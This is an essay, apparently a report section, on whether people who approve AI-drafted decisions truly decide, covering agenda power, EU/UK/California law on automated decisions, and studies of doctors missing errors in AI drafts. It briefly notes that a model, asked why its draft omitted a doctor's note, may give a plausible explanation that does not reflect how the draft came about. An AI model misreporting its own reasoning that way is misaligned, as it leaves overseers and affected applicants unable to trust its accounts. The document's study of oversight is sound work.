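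Being necessary doesn't make someone the decision maker, though. If one clerk posts all the office's letters, no refusal reaches an applicant without him, but nobody thinks he refused the claims. He has no right to hold back letters he disagrees with. The argument therefore depends heavily on the officer's power to refuse approval.

### Could the officer have refused?

The officer has the formal power to reject a draft if the software has a reject button and her job description lets her use it. Whether she can reject it in practice depends on her time, information, competence and authority, and on what happens to her if she does.

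The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a hypothetical AI system that sorts students' requests for support, sets their priority and drafts replies. A member of staff sees a summary of each case and can approve, edit or refer it. She may have dozens of cases waiting, and approving may take one click while rejecting takes several steps or a written justification. A diagram of the process would still show her review as a human decision.

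People can also lack the authority their position suggests. Crootof and colleagues mention the clerk at a motor vehicle office who can only tell complainants "that's all the computer will let me do". In their more serious example, many US states require doctors and pharmacists to consult an algorithm before they prescribe or dispense controlled drugs such as opioids. The company behind the algorithm insists that its risk score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules the score risks prosecution for overprescribing. The doctor may have the training, information and legal authority to disagree, and still find it very hard to do so.

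A defender of the argument could reply that refusing is hard in these cases but not impossible. The benefits officer could slow down, complain about her workload or leave letters unsigned, so if she keeps signing, that is her choice. This is partly right, because she has decided to sign letters she hasn't checked. But that decision is about how to get through the queue, and it doesn't show that she decided anything about this applicant's claim.

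Missing information is a bigger problem for the second premise than missing time. An officer in a hurry at least knows she is skipping something. If she doesn't know the doctor's note exists, she can't weigh it, even with all afternoon to think and a manager who welcomes disagreement.

### A veto covers only what the draft offers

The third premise can fail even if the officer has time, authority and the whole file, because she may have the final say without controlling which options she is given. Political scientists call control over the options "agenda power."

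The officer thinks the best response to a claim is to ask the applicant for a missing bank statement. Her second choice is to refuse the claim, since the applicant could then appeal, and the worst outcome is another month without an answer. The software only lets her approve or reject a draft, and a rejected draft goes back into the queue for a month. She will sign a request for the statement if the model drafts one, but she will also sign a refusal, because it is better than delay. She gives final approval in both cases and her preferences are the same, but the applicant's result depends on the draft.

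An edit button would let the officer change the refusal into a request for evidence, if she thinks of it. *Towards Selection as Power* (2026) distinguishes *Y*, the set of options that the rules allow, from *S*, the set that the AI presents. The AI can leave allowed options out of *S*, rank some above others, or attach reasons that favour one of them. For a benefits claim, *Y* might contain granting, granting in part, asking for evidence and refusing, while *S* contains only refusing. An officer who can only veto what is in *S* can't choose any of the other three options.

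AI has some of this power before there are any options. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI systems first define what a decision is about, for example by turning need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. If the model's summary describes a claim as a missed deadline rather than an illness, the officer will probably look up the rules on deadlines.

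*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) overgeneralizes when it concludes that AI systems that structure people's choices are "effectively functioning as decision-makers", even if humans formally keep the final authority. In a trading game for *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people could ask an AI for help with making and answering offers. They valued its help with making offers, but when they had to accept or reject an offer, they kept their initial decision 96% of the time, even when the AI recommended the opposite.

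Convincing advice doesn't always change behaviour either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a donation with a chatbot or another person, or gave them no advice. Participants found the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their donation decisions did not differ between the three conditions.

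In the trading game, people had already chosen before they saw the AI's advice, and the choice was simple, with quick feedback. An officer who first learns of a claim by reading a fully drafted refusal has much less to compare the draft with.

### Ministers, judges, speechwriters and customers

People were approving other people's drafts long before AI. An official sends a minister a submission that describes a problem, sets out some options and recommends one. The minister may spend five minutes on it, but we still say the minister decided. Officials do influence the decision by choosing which options to present, and an old complaint is that they put the one they want between two absurd ones. But a minister can call the official in, ask what the submission leaves out and send it back. The official also usually knows the minister's policy and writes with it in mind.

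A judge who adopts a law clerk's draft has often decided who wins before the clerk starts writing. At the US Supreme Court, the justices vote on a case before anyone drafts the majority opinion. The draft then gives reasons for a decision the justices have already made, whereas the benefits officer receives the reasons and the result together. Courts can also treat a text as the judge's own without asking how closely the judge considered it. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court criticised trial judges for copying findings that the winning side had written, but held that the findings were still the trial court's own.

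An executive usually tells a speechwriter what she wants to say, so the commitments in the speech are hers even if the writer chose the words. If the writer adds a promise to keep every factory open and the executive reads it out without noticing, the company may have to honour the promise, but it would be odd to say she decided to keep the factories open.

A signature can make someone responsible for a text without showing that she decided what it says. A customer who signs a car rental contract without reading it has the final say, because she can refuse to sign, and her signature generally binds her to all the terms. She decided to rent the car, but she didn't decide what the contract says about damaged tyres.

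The officer resembles the judge if she works out the result from the file before she opens the draft. She resembles the minister if she knows the main alternatives and can question the draft. If she does neither, she is closer to the customer, except that the decision she signs applies to somebody else.

Replacing the human drafter with a machine makes it harder for the officer to be like the minister. An official who hides an option may have to explain why and could lose her job, which gives her a reason to mention her doubts. A model has no job to lose, and if the officer asks why it left out the doctor's note, it will write a plausible answer that may not describe how the draft came about. The people who set up the system can answer for its instructions, but they have never seen this applicant's file.

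Volume also matters, because at ninety seconds a letter, the officer could approve 280 letters in a seven-hour day, far more than a minister could expect from a team of human drafters. The letters would also all read equally well. A vague paragraph in a colleague's draft may show where she was unsure, and the approver may know which colleagues are careless with dates. But a model can write just as smoothly about a document it has overlooked.

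A model can, however, write a second draft in favor of granting the claim with almost no extra work. Giving the officer both drafts would return to her some of the power to set the agenda. The office would still have to make sure that both drafts drew on the whole file.

### If the draft had leaned the other way

These cases suggest a test: whether the same officer, given the same file, would also have signed a draft granting the claim. If so, the draft determined the outcome, whereas the officer made the decision if she would have changed that draft to a refusal. Experimenters can run this test on groups by randomly assigning opposite drafts and estimating the flip rate, or how often the outcome changes with the draft. Nobody can run it on a single letter, because the officer can't see the same file for the first time twice.

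The test is not whether the officer was necessary or whether she could have managed without the model. The table compares an officer who signs every draft she receives with one who studies the file before opening the draft.

| Imagined change | What it tests | Signs whatever arrives | Studies the file first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer never signs | Whether she is necessary | No letter goes out | No letter goes out |
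| The draft recommends the opposite | Whether the result follows the draft | The result changes | The result stays the same |
| The model is unavailable | Whether she can judge without it | Unclear, as she has formed no judgement | She reaches the same result |

The last row comes from Baum and Laux, who ask whether a person could have formed the same judgement independently. They point out that this ability can fade. For example, a doctor who has long worked with an AI warning system may come to see danger in the system's terms, which affects her judgement even when she overrules the system. Similarly, a benefits officer who has read only summaries for three years may have learned to see only the facts that summaries usually contain.

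Approval rates are a poor substitute for the test. Suppose an officer signs 95 of 100 drafts. She might have reached the same result by herself in 90 of those cases and given way to the AI in the other five, or she might have formed no opinion about any of them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first decision already matches the AI's advice. They need to know what the person thought beforehand, which is why *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes access to a prediction the person made before seeing the AI's.

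An office could get this information by having the officer record a provisional decision before seeing the draft. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends this, along with asking people for their reasons both when they agree with the AI and when they disagree, and auditing a sample of the agreements. Reading every file first would use up most of the time the model saves, but an office could do it for one letter in twenty and still learn a lot about its officers.

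### Agreeing for one's own reasons

An argument about free will shows where the counterfactual test can go wrong. The principle of alternative possibilities holds that a person is responsible for an act "only if she could have done otherwise" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*, 2020). Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility*, challenged this principle by describing situations in which a person could not have acted differently, but the conditions that ruled out the alternatives did not bring about the act.

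*Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression* retells the best-known case, in which Black wants Jones to do something. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and will step in only if Jones is going to choose differently. Suppose Jones, for his own reasons, chooses what Black wants, so Black never steps in. Jones had no alternative, but the choice still seems to be his.

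An AI draft can play Black's role. Suppose the officer reads the file and concludes that she must refuse the claim because the applicant's savings are over the limit. She then opens the draft, which refuses the claim for the same reason, and signs it. But she is tired, and if the draft had granted the claim, she would have assumed that she had misread the savings and signed it anyway. By the counterfactual test, the draft determined the outcome, even though she refused the claim because of her own reading of the file. The test measures how easily a draft could have swayed her, which is not always the same as what led to her decision.

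Philosophers still argue about Frankfurt's cases. One objection is that Jones must give some early sign of what he will choose, so he keeps a small "flicker" of an alternative. According to *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, Frankfurt replies that such a sign is not a morally significant action. Alvarez's deeper objection, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’*, is that if something could cause Jones to do what he cannot avoid doing, the result would not count as his action. The officer's case avoids both problems because nothing would have forced her to sign. It requires only that she would have deferred to a different draft but did not need to defer to this one.

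Frankfurt proposed replacing the old principle. In the philosopher Richard Holton's lecture notes, the new version is that people are not responsible for an act if they did it only because they could not have done otherwise. A parallel rule for approvers would be that the decision is not theirs if they signed only because they were following the draft. The word "only" makes this rule hard to apply because, as Holton points out, an act can have several sufficient causes. The officer may believe that the claim fails and also have forty letters waiting, when either would have been enough to make her sign. The rule gives no clear answer in such cases, which are probably common in busy offices.

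Having one's own reasons also takes more than happening to agree with a draft. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, describes Susan, a recruiter who values team spirit and diversity and is wary of workaholics. She uses a tool that ranks applicants but doesn't know exactly how it weighs experience against other qualities. If she follows the ranking without understanding what drove it, the choice is less her own, even if the tool's values match hers by chance. For Zeiser, the decision expresses Susan's judgement only if she has some insight into the tool's values. An officer who signs a refusal without reading it, but would have agreed with it if she had read the file, is in the same position.

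This could be too demanding, since everyone relies on experts whose methods they can't inspect. Zeiser accepts that, and suggests that ownership of a decision comes in degrees, depending partly on how far a person unknowingly hands over value judgements.

Experiments also suggest that people distinguish a conclusion from the reasons for it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants chose which AI adviser they would ask about a dilemma. In 40% of cases they picked the one that shared their reasons but recommended a different decision, in 31% the one that shared both, and in 29% the one that shared only their decision.

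People can also move towards a recommendation that has not convinced them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants ranked investments, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their ranking. Those who began further from the AI's recommendation tended to move further towards it (a correlation of 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect relationship), but they also tended to rate it as less correct. The first result is partly arithmetic, because the 14.6% who already agreed with the AI could not move closer. The lower ratings are harder to explain this way. Some participants apparently moved towards advice they doubted, and an approver can do the same.

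The third premise therefore needs to be stricter. The approver makes the decision if she knows the main alternatives and chooses one for her own reasons. People who approve drafts often meet this condition, but having the last say is not enough to meet it.

### Nine reasons to put a person in the loop

An organisation may want a person to approve its letters even if she decides very little. *Humanwashing* (2026) calls a typical definition of "human in the loop" so vague "as to be practically meaningless", partly because it doesn't specify what the person is for. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles, and one person can have several. The table applies their list to the officer who spends ninety seconds on a refusal and changes two words.

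| Role | What the person is there for | How the officer does |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | To fix errors and bias, and allow for unusual circumstances | Mostly fails, because she can't see what the summary omits |
| Resilience | To take over or stop the system when it breaks down | Succeeds only if she can still decide claims without the model |
| Justification | To give reasons for the decision | Can repeat the letter's reasons, but not defend them from the file |
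| Dignity | To treat the applicant as a person rather than as data | Doubtful, since she hardly considers the applicant's situation |
| Accountability | To be the one who is liable or takes the blame | Succeeds on paper, because she signed |
| Stand-in | To show that someone has done something about the risks of automation | Succeeds |
| Friction | To slow the system down | Succeeds, as no more than 40 letters an hour can leave |
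| "Warm body" | To keep a job for a human | Succeeds |
| Interface | To help people deal with the system | Fails, unless she also talks to applicants |

The officer does best in the roles that require the least of her, such as the stand-in and "warm body" roles, which she could fill without reading anything. To correct a decision, she needs both the power to change it and enough information to know when she should. To justify it, she needs to understand the reasons but doesn't need the power to change anything, so a colleague who had studied the file but couldn't alter the letter would do this better than she does.

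An applicant might ask why her doctor's note made no difference. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, hold that a system is transparent to people in a given role only if it can supply the information the role requires. If the officer's screen never showed the note, the officer can't truthfully explain how anyone weighed it. An explanation invented afterwards might satisfy the applicant, but it would be false.

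Michigan's experience shows that human correction can help a lot and still leave many errors. The state used an automated system called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of its accusations to be wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so review may not explain the whole gap. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

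### Naming the role

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which role a person is supposed to fill, take account of the setting, and then regulate the whole system around her, including the software, her training and her workload. US railway rules, one of their models, require designers of some automatic train controls to keep the operator actively involved for at least thirty minutes at a time, to tell her what the automation is doing and why, and to limit displays to seven colours.

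The role the benefits office names for its officer would affect what it has to build. If she is there to correct errors, she needs the file beside the letter, a shorter queue and a reject button as easy to use as the approve button. If she is there to add friction, a 24-hour delay in the software would do that without her. If she is there to give applicants a human hearing, she should probably be talking to them rather than signing letters.

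Some organisations would rather not say what role the human approver plays. Crootof and colleagues doubt that any designer would openly call a person a "liability sponge", someone meant to absorb the blame. They also warn that professions may defend their jobs by claiming to correct errors. Regulators could offer lighter scrutiny to organisations that describe the role convincingly, and fine those that refuse or mislead. That might help, but a benefits office could still write "correction" in an officer's job description and allow only ninety seconds to review each letter.

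Their models also come from railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where the main goal is to prevent injuries and deaths. It is much harder to measure whether an officer has protected someone's dignity or made a fair exception. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that the burdens of detailed rules may outweigh their benefits. In such cases, performance standards or audits of the AI system may work better than a human in the loop.

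Baum and Laux also argue that an officer who has to sign every letter is part of the process, which makes it hard for her to judge it from outside. They suggest having someone else look for patterns across many decisions. In the benefits office, a second official could notice that the model's drafts rarely mention doctors' notes, a pattern the officer would struggle to see one letter at a time.

The proposal works best for correction, because an office can test it. The second official could slip ten letters with known omissions into the queue and count how many the officer catches. If she catches only two, the office can give her more time, improve the summaries or stop describing her as a safeguard.

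## Legal tests of whether a human made a decision about a person

Whether the officer or the model refused the claim also affects what the applicant can demand. Under EU law, if a machine alone makes an important decision about someone, she can put her side of the case, contest the result, find out how the machine reached it and ask for a person to intervene. If the officer's signature makes the refusal a human decision, the applicant has only the ordinary rights of anyone dealing with a benefits office, such as the right to appeal.

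An organisation can therefore avoid a lot of trouble by adding a person to the end of an automated process. Lawmakers and regulators have tried to prevent this by specifying what the person must do.

### "Solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that this right is a ban in principle, which an organisation can break even if the person affected never invokes the right.

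The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Someone who claims sickness benefit isn't entering into a contract, and her consent would hardly be free if she needed the money. The office would therefore need a law that authorises automated refusals. The conditions are stricter for health data such as a doctor's note, which an automated decision may use only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law.

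One click by a human is not enough to stop a decision from being "solely" automated under Article 22. Under the EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, an organisation cannot escape the article by fabricating human involvement, and oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the machine's results without influencing them does not count as meaningful oversight. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a site where law firms publish, similarly say the human must exercise "real reflection and deliberation".

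The benefits officer has the authority and probably the competence, but her review of the relevant data falls short because she read a summary instead of the file.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined this kind of involvement at Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The judges considered the review little more than a symbolic act, partly because Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, so a benefits office would also have to show what its officer did, and her signature alone would be weak evidence of that.

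### SCHUFA and the score that was already a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. After a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ, she asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

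The Hesse data protection authority rejected her complaint. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU checked the three conditions of Article 22 in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges gave it a broad meaning that can include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
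2. It must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that a computer had calculated the score.
3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies for a loan, a low score leads the bank to refuse "in almost all cases".

The CJEU concluded that SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which the lender "draws strongly".

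The judges dealt with the second condition in a few lines. They had already identified the score as the decision, so they asked only whether a human had helped to calculate it. Even if a bank employee looked at OQ's application and signed the loan refusal, this could matter only as evidence of how strongly the bank relied on the score.

SCHUFA's argument would also have left a gap in the law. If the score had been a "preparatory act", OQ could not have demanded that SCHUFA explain it, because SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision. The bank could not have explained the score either, since it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates one.

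The judgment does not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score to draw on it "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of lenders' practice. If lenders refuse almost all applicants with low scores, that is good evidence of the score's influence, but it has the same weakness as an officer's approval rate, because some lenders might have refused the same people without the score.

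The gap that worried the judges arose because three parties were involved, and one company held the knowledge while another made the final refusal. A benefits office that runs its own model could argue that it has no such gap. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the judges had already interpreted "decision" broadly before they cited the gap as further support.

A draft also contains more than a score does. The model's recommendation to refuse is easy to compare with a low credit score, and if officers follow nearly all such recommendations, the recommendation may already be the decision. A summary without a recommendation could still lead the officer to refuse, but a lawyer would struggle to call it a decision about the applicant. The SCHUFA reasoning is easiest to apply when the machine influences the officer through a single result.

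A later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, also concerned an automated credit assessment and dealt with the explanation that people can demand. According to a Mondaq review of the year's rulings, the CJEU held that the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over a formula is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. An organisation that claims trade secrets must show them to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing rights.

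This would be hard for an office that uses a model to write refusals. The office could list the documents it gave the model, but it might not be able to tell the applicant how much weight her missed deadline had compared with her illness.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new wording would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of when organisations may make them. It would also have let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

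The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were also wary. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the change from the Council's first compromise text. According to Barczentewicz's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), by May the Council had kept parts of the rewrite but restored the "right not to be subject" wording. It had also moved the point about contracts from the binding article to a recital, an explanatory passage that accompanies the law. Barczentewicz, who favours lighter rules, regrets this move because he considers the point the Commission's most useful clarification.

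The June draft of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) kept the recital, which explains that a company may automate a decision even if a human could also make it, but should choose the less intrusive of equally effective automated methods.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and that any line of the text could still change in the talks that follow. Until then the existing Article 22 applies. The dispute has mostly concerned when organisations may leave people out of decisions. The Commission's version kept the word "solely", and even if it had passed, regulators and courts would still have had to determine how much an approver must do.

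### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone.

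In Britain, at least, the regulators' idea of a token gesture is now part of the statute. The words "in the taking of the decision" also exclude an engineer who wrote the model's instructions, because he or she shaped every refusal but did not take part in deciding this one. They also exclude a colleague who looks at the case only after the letter has gone out.

The law has become less strict about decisions that count as automated. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", in effect since 5 February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform people, let them comment, offer human intervention and let them contest the result. An office therefore has less reason to pretend that a person decided. But the law firm Wiggin notes that strict limits remain for sensitive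 data. Sickness benefit claims contain a lot of health data, so the office still has a strong reason to call the officer's involvement in them meaningful.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance titled *Automated decision-making, including profiling* for consultation on 31 March 2026. According to Wiggin, the ICO wants to define "decision" broadly. This would make it harder for an organisation to argue that its system only sorted or recommended.

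According to an article for employers on Chambers, a legal directory, the human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome, and their involvement must be "active and genuine". The benefits officer clearly has the ability and the authority. It is harder to say whether ninety seconds of reading is active and genuine, and the answer could differ between two officers with the same powers.

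In an assessment of the draft guidance's likely effects, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Some of the inconsistency may be evasion, but some probably comes from uncertainty about what "meaningful" requires.

### California's three requirements

California has the most specific test. Its privacy agency, the CPPA, regulates technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making when businesses use it for significant decisions about consumers, such as decisions on jobs or loans. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. As National Law Review explains, a technology replaces human decision-making if there is no human involvement, and involvement counts only if the person meets three requirements:

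1. She knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
2. She reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information.
3. She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Each requirement excludes a different kind of approver. A new employee who doesn't know what the model leaves out of its summaries fails the first. The benefits officer fails the second because she never opened the file in her ninety seconds. A clerk whose manager forbids him to depart from the recommendation fails the third.

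An earlier draft of the rules would have covered many more approvers, because it included technology that "substantially" facilitated a human decision, which the CPPA defined as using the technology's output as "a key factor". Under that draft, an officer who studied the whole file for an hour and then gave the model's recommendation real weight would have used a regulated technology. Under the final rules she would not, because her own analysis takes the case outside them. The final rules replaced a test of the machine's influence, like the one the CJEU applied in SCHUFA, with a test of the human's work.

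Some commenters still thought the final definition was too broad, but the CPPA disagreed in *FSOR Appendix B*, its published replies to comments. The employment law firm Littler tells employers that meaningful human involvement can remove a tool from the rules "entirely", but concedes that the required degree of involvement may not be practical in some situations. An employer with thousands of applications might have to choose between paying people to analyse them and admitting that software makes the decisions.

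### The AI Act's "preparatory" tasks

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption covers four kinds of work:

- a narrow procedural task
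- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment
- a task "preparatory" to an assessment

The Act's recitals give indexing, searching and translating documents as examples of preparation. The Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines with practical examples of systems on both sides of the line.

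In SCHUFA, the CJEU refused to treat a score as merely preparatory if the lender relied heavily on it. The requirement that a system not materially influence the outcome should have a similar effect here. Using a model to recommend refusal and write the letter goes well beyond preparation. The office would have a much better case for the exemption if the officer decided each claim from the file and used the model only to word the letter.

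A tool that only summarises files is harder to classify. Its developer would call it preparatory, but its selection of facts for the officer can decide the outcome. The exemption also never applies to a system that profiles people, and a tool that weighs an applicant's income and health against the rules when summarising a file is arguably profiling. Developers make the first assessment of whether their tool is exempt and must document it, so many borderline tools will probably be treated as exempt at first.

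Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

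Under the privacy rules, an office can avoid obligations by involving a human, but an officer's signature on each letter does not make a model less high-risk under the AI Act. The Act also requires that she be able to oversee the model, though Article 14 mainly concerns what the system allows her to do, not whether she does it.

These duties do not apply yet. The part of the Digital Omnibus that amended the AI Act came into force in July 2026. As Barczentewicz reports, it postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

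### The benefits officer under each test

In the table, the officer again signs after ninety seconds without opening the file. California's rules bind businesses, not public authorities, so in the California row she refuses loans for a private lender.

| Test | Requirement | Useful evidence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, "solely" | Meaningful oversight by someone who can change the decision and considers all relevant data | Whether she opened the file, and how often she changes outcomes | Automated, because she saw only what the model selected |
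| SCHUFA | No automated result on which the final decision "draws strongly" | How many recommended refusals become refusals, and what officers decide without a recommendation | Automated if nearly all do, though the office could dispute that the ruling covers a single organisation |
| UK | Meaningful human involvement in taking the decision | Time per letter, her authority, records of her reasons | Probably automated, but the closest case |
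| California | Understanding, analysis of the output and other relevant information, and authority | Training records, file access logs, reversed recommendations | Automated, because she analysed nothing beyond the output |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | A system that does not materially influence the outcome | The developer's documents and the system's actual use | High-risk, however carefully she reads |
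| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people understand, question and override the output | The screen she works with, and tests with faulty drafts | Doubtful if the screen makes omissions hard to find |

If the officer studied the file before opening the draft, she would meet the GDPR, UK and California standards. The outcome under SCHUFA would be less predictable. If she and the model nearly always agreed, the office would need a record of her provisional decisions to show that it did not draw strongly on the model.

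Most of the useful evidence is in the office's own systems. An applicant would have to persuade a regulator or court to obtain the logs before she could find out whether she had the rights that come with an automated decision.

### Do these tests protect anyone?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them, and experiments on weak review give this claim considerable support. He also argues that the policies do harm by legitimising systems that governments should not use. An agency can answer doubts about a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and that person, rather than the officials who bought the system, is blamed when something goes wrong.

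Adding the word "meaningful" does not fully solve this problem. If the benefits office taught the officer how the model works, put the file on her screen, confirmed her authority in writing and gave her ten minutes for each letter, it would have a strong case under all three privacy rules. She might still read the file with the summary in mind and overlook the doctor's note. The tests mainly assess whether she was in a position to judge, not how well people in that position do so.

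Defenders of the tests can reply that a defined minimum is better than none. Without one, a signature would be enough, and Uber's drivers would have had a much weaker case. California's three requirements give a lawyer specific records to request, such as the training records and the list of reversed recommendations. A demanding minimum can also discourage organisations from pretending that a human decides, because one that can't afford real analysis may find it cheaper to admit that a machine decides and give people the rights that follow.

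The reply is convincing as a defence of having a standard, but less so as a defence of privacy rules that withdraw the applicant's extra rights once an organisation meets it. Two people could lose the same benefit because a summary left out the same doctor's note. If the machine refused the claim by itself, the applicant can demand human intervention and an explanation. If a conscientious officer spent ten minutes on the claim and missed the omission, the applicant can demand neither under these rules.

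Lawmakers could keep a minimum standard for human involvement but stop making the applicant's rights depend on it. Article 86 of the AI Act partly does this. If an organisation uses the output of a listed high-risk system as the basis for a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. She does not have to prove that the decision was solely automated.

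Green would put the burden on the agency much earlier. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify the choice publicly, show evidence that people can oversee the algorithm as it proposes, and obtain democratic approval. The benefits office would have to test officers on drafts with known omissions before sending the first real letter. The main drawback is the time this takes. Suppliers now replace their models every few months, so an office that spent a year gaining approval for one model could end up with evidence about a product no longer on sale.

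## What people do with the AI drafts they approve

Researchers have already given doctors and data analysts the kind of test that Green wants for benefits officers. Their results concern two failures. An approver can miss an error, as the officer does when the summary leaves out the doctor's note, or defer to the model on a question that has no single right answer, such as whether an applicant's excuse for missing a deadline is good enough to earn another month.

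If she misses the note, a colleague can later use it to prove that the draft was wrong, but nobody can prove her wrong about the extra month, because a careful officer could have decided either way. The only sign of the machine's influence would be that her decisions changed when its recommendations did, so experimenters have to measure this failure differently.

### Four faulty drafts in eighteen

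Some health systems use AI to draft replies to messages patients send through online portals. A doctor can edit the draft, send it unchanged or write her own reply. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this work in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore-Washington area handled 18 patient messages with AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

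On average, the doctors corrected one third of the faulty drafts. For each draft, at least 13 of the 20 missed the error. Only one doctor corrected all four, and the trade magazine Medical Economics reported that the other 19 each "sent" at least one reply with an error in it.

Biro and colleagues also report that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited. Since about 67% went out with the error still in them, roughly a quarter must have gone out after the doctor had changed something else. Those doctors had read at least part of the draft and edited it until they were satisfied. The benefits officer's two changed words are the same kind of evidence.

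In a survey, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use, even though the doctors had just missed most of the planted mistakes. Their impression is understandable, since most of the drafts had no planted mistake.

This was a small simulation with no real patients, and more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. If errors are rarer in practice, fewer will reach patients, but doctors will also have less reason to keep looking for them.

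In real clinics, doctors have used AI drafts sparingly. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the system logs of 75 health professionals in New York between October 2023 and August 2024 and reported a usage rate of 19.4%. Better prompts raised the rate from 12% to 20%. The software gave staff more to look through because it drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

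*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports a similar pattern in other live pilots, where few clinicians used the drafts and nearly every draft needed editing. The drafts tended to be longer than the clinicians' own replies. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) also reports that errors and unnecessary details in drafts can give physicians more editing to do.

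These clinicians did not sign every draft they received, but their low use of the drafts doesn't show that they caught the errors in the ones they sent. A doctor can discard one draft because it is too long and still miss a wrong dose in the next because she likes it. As the drafts improve, doctors will probably use more of them and find fewer reasons to read them closely.

### Automation bias

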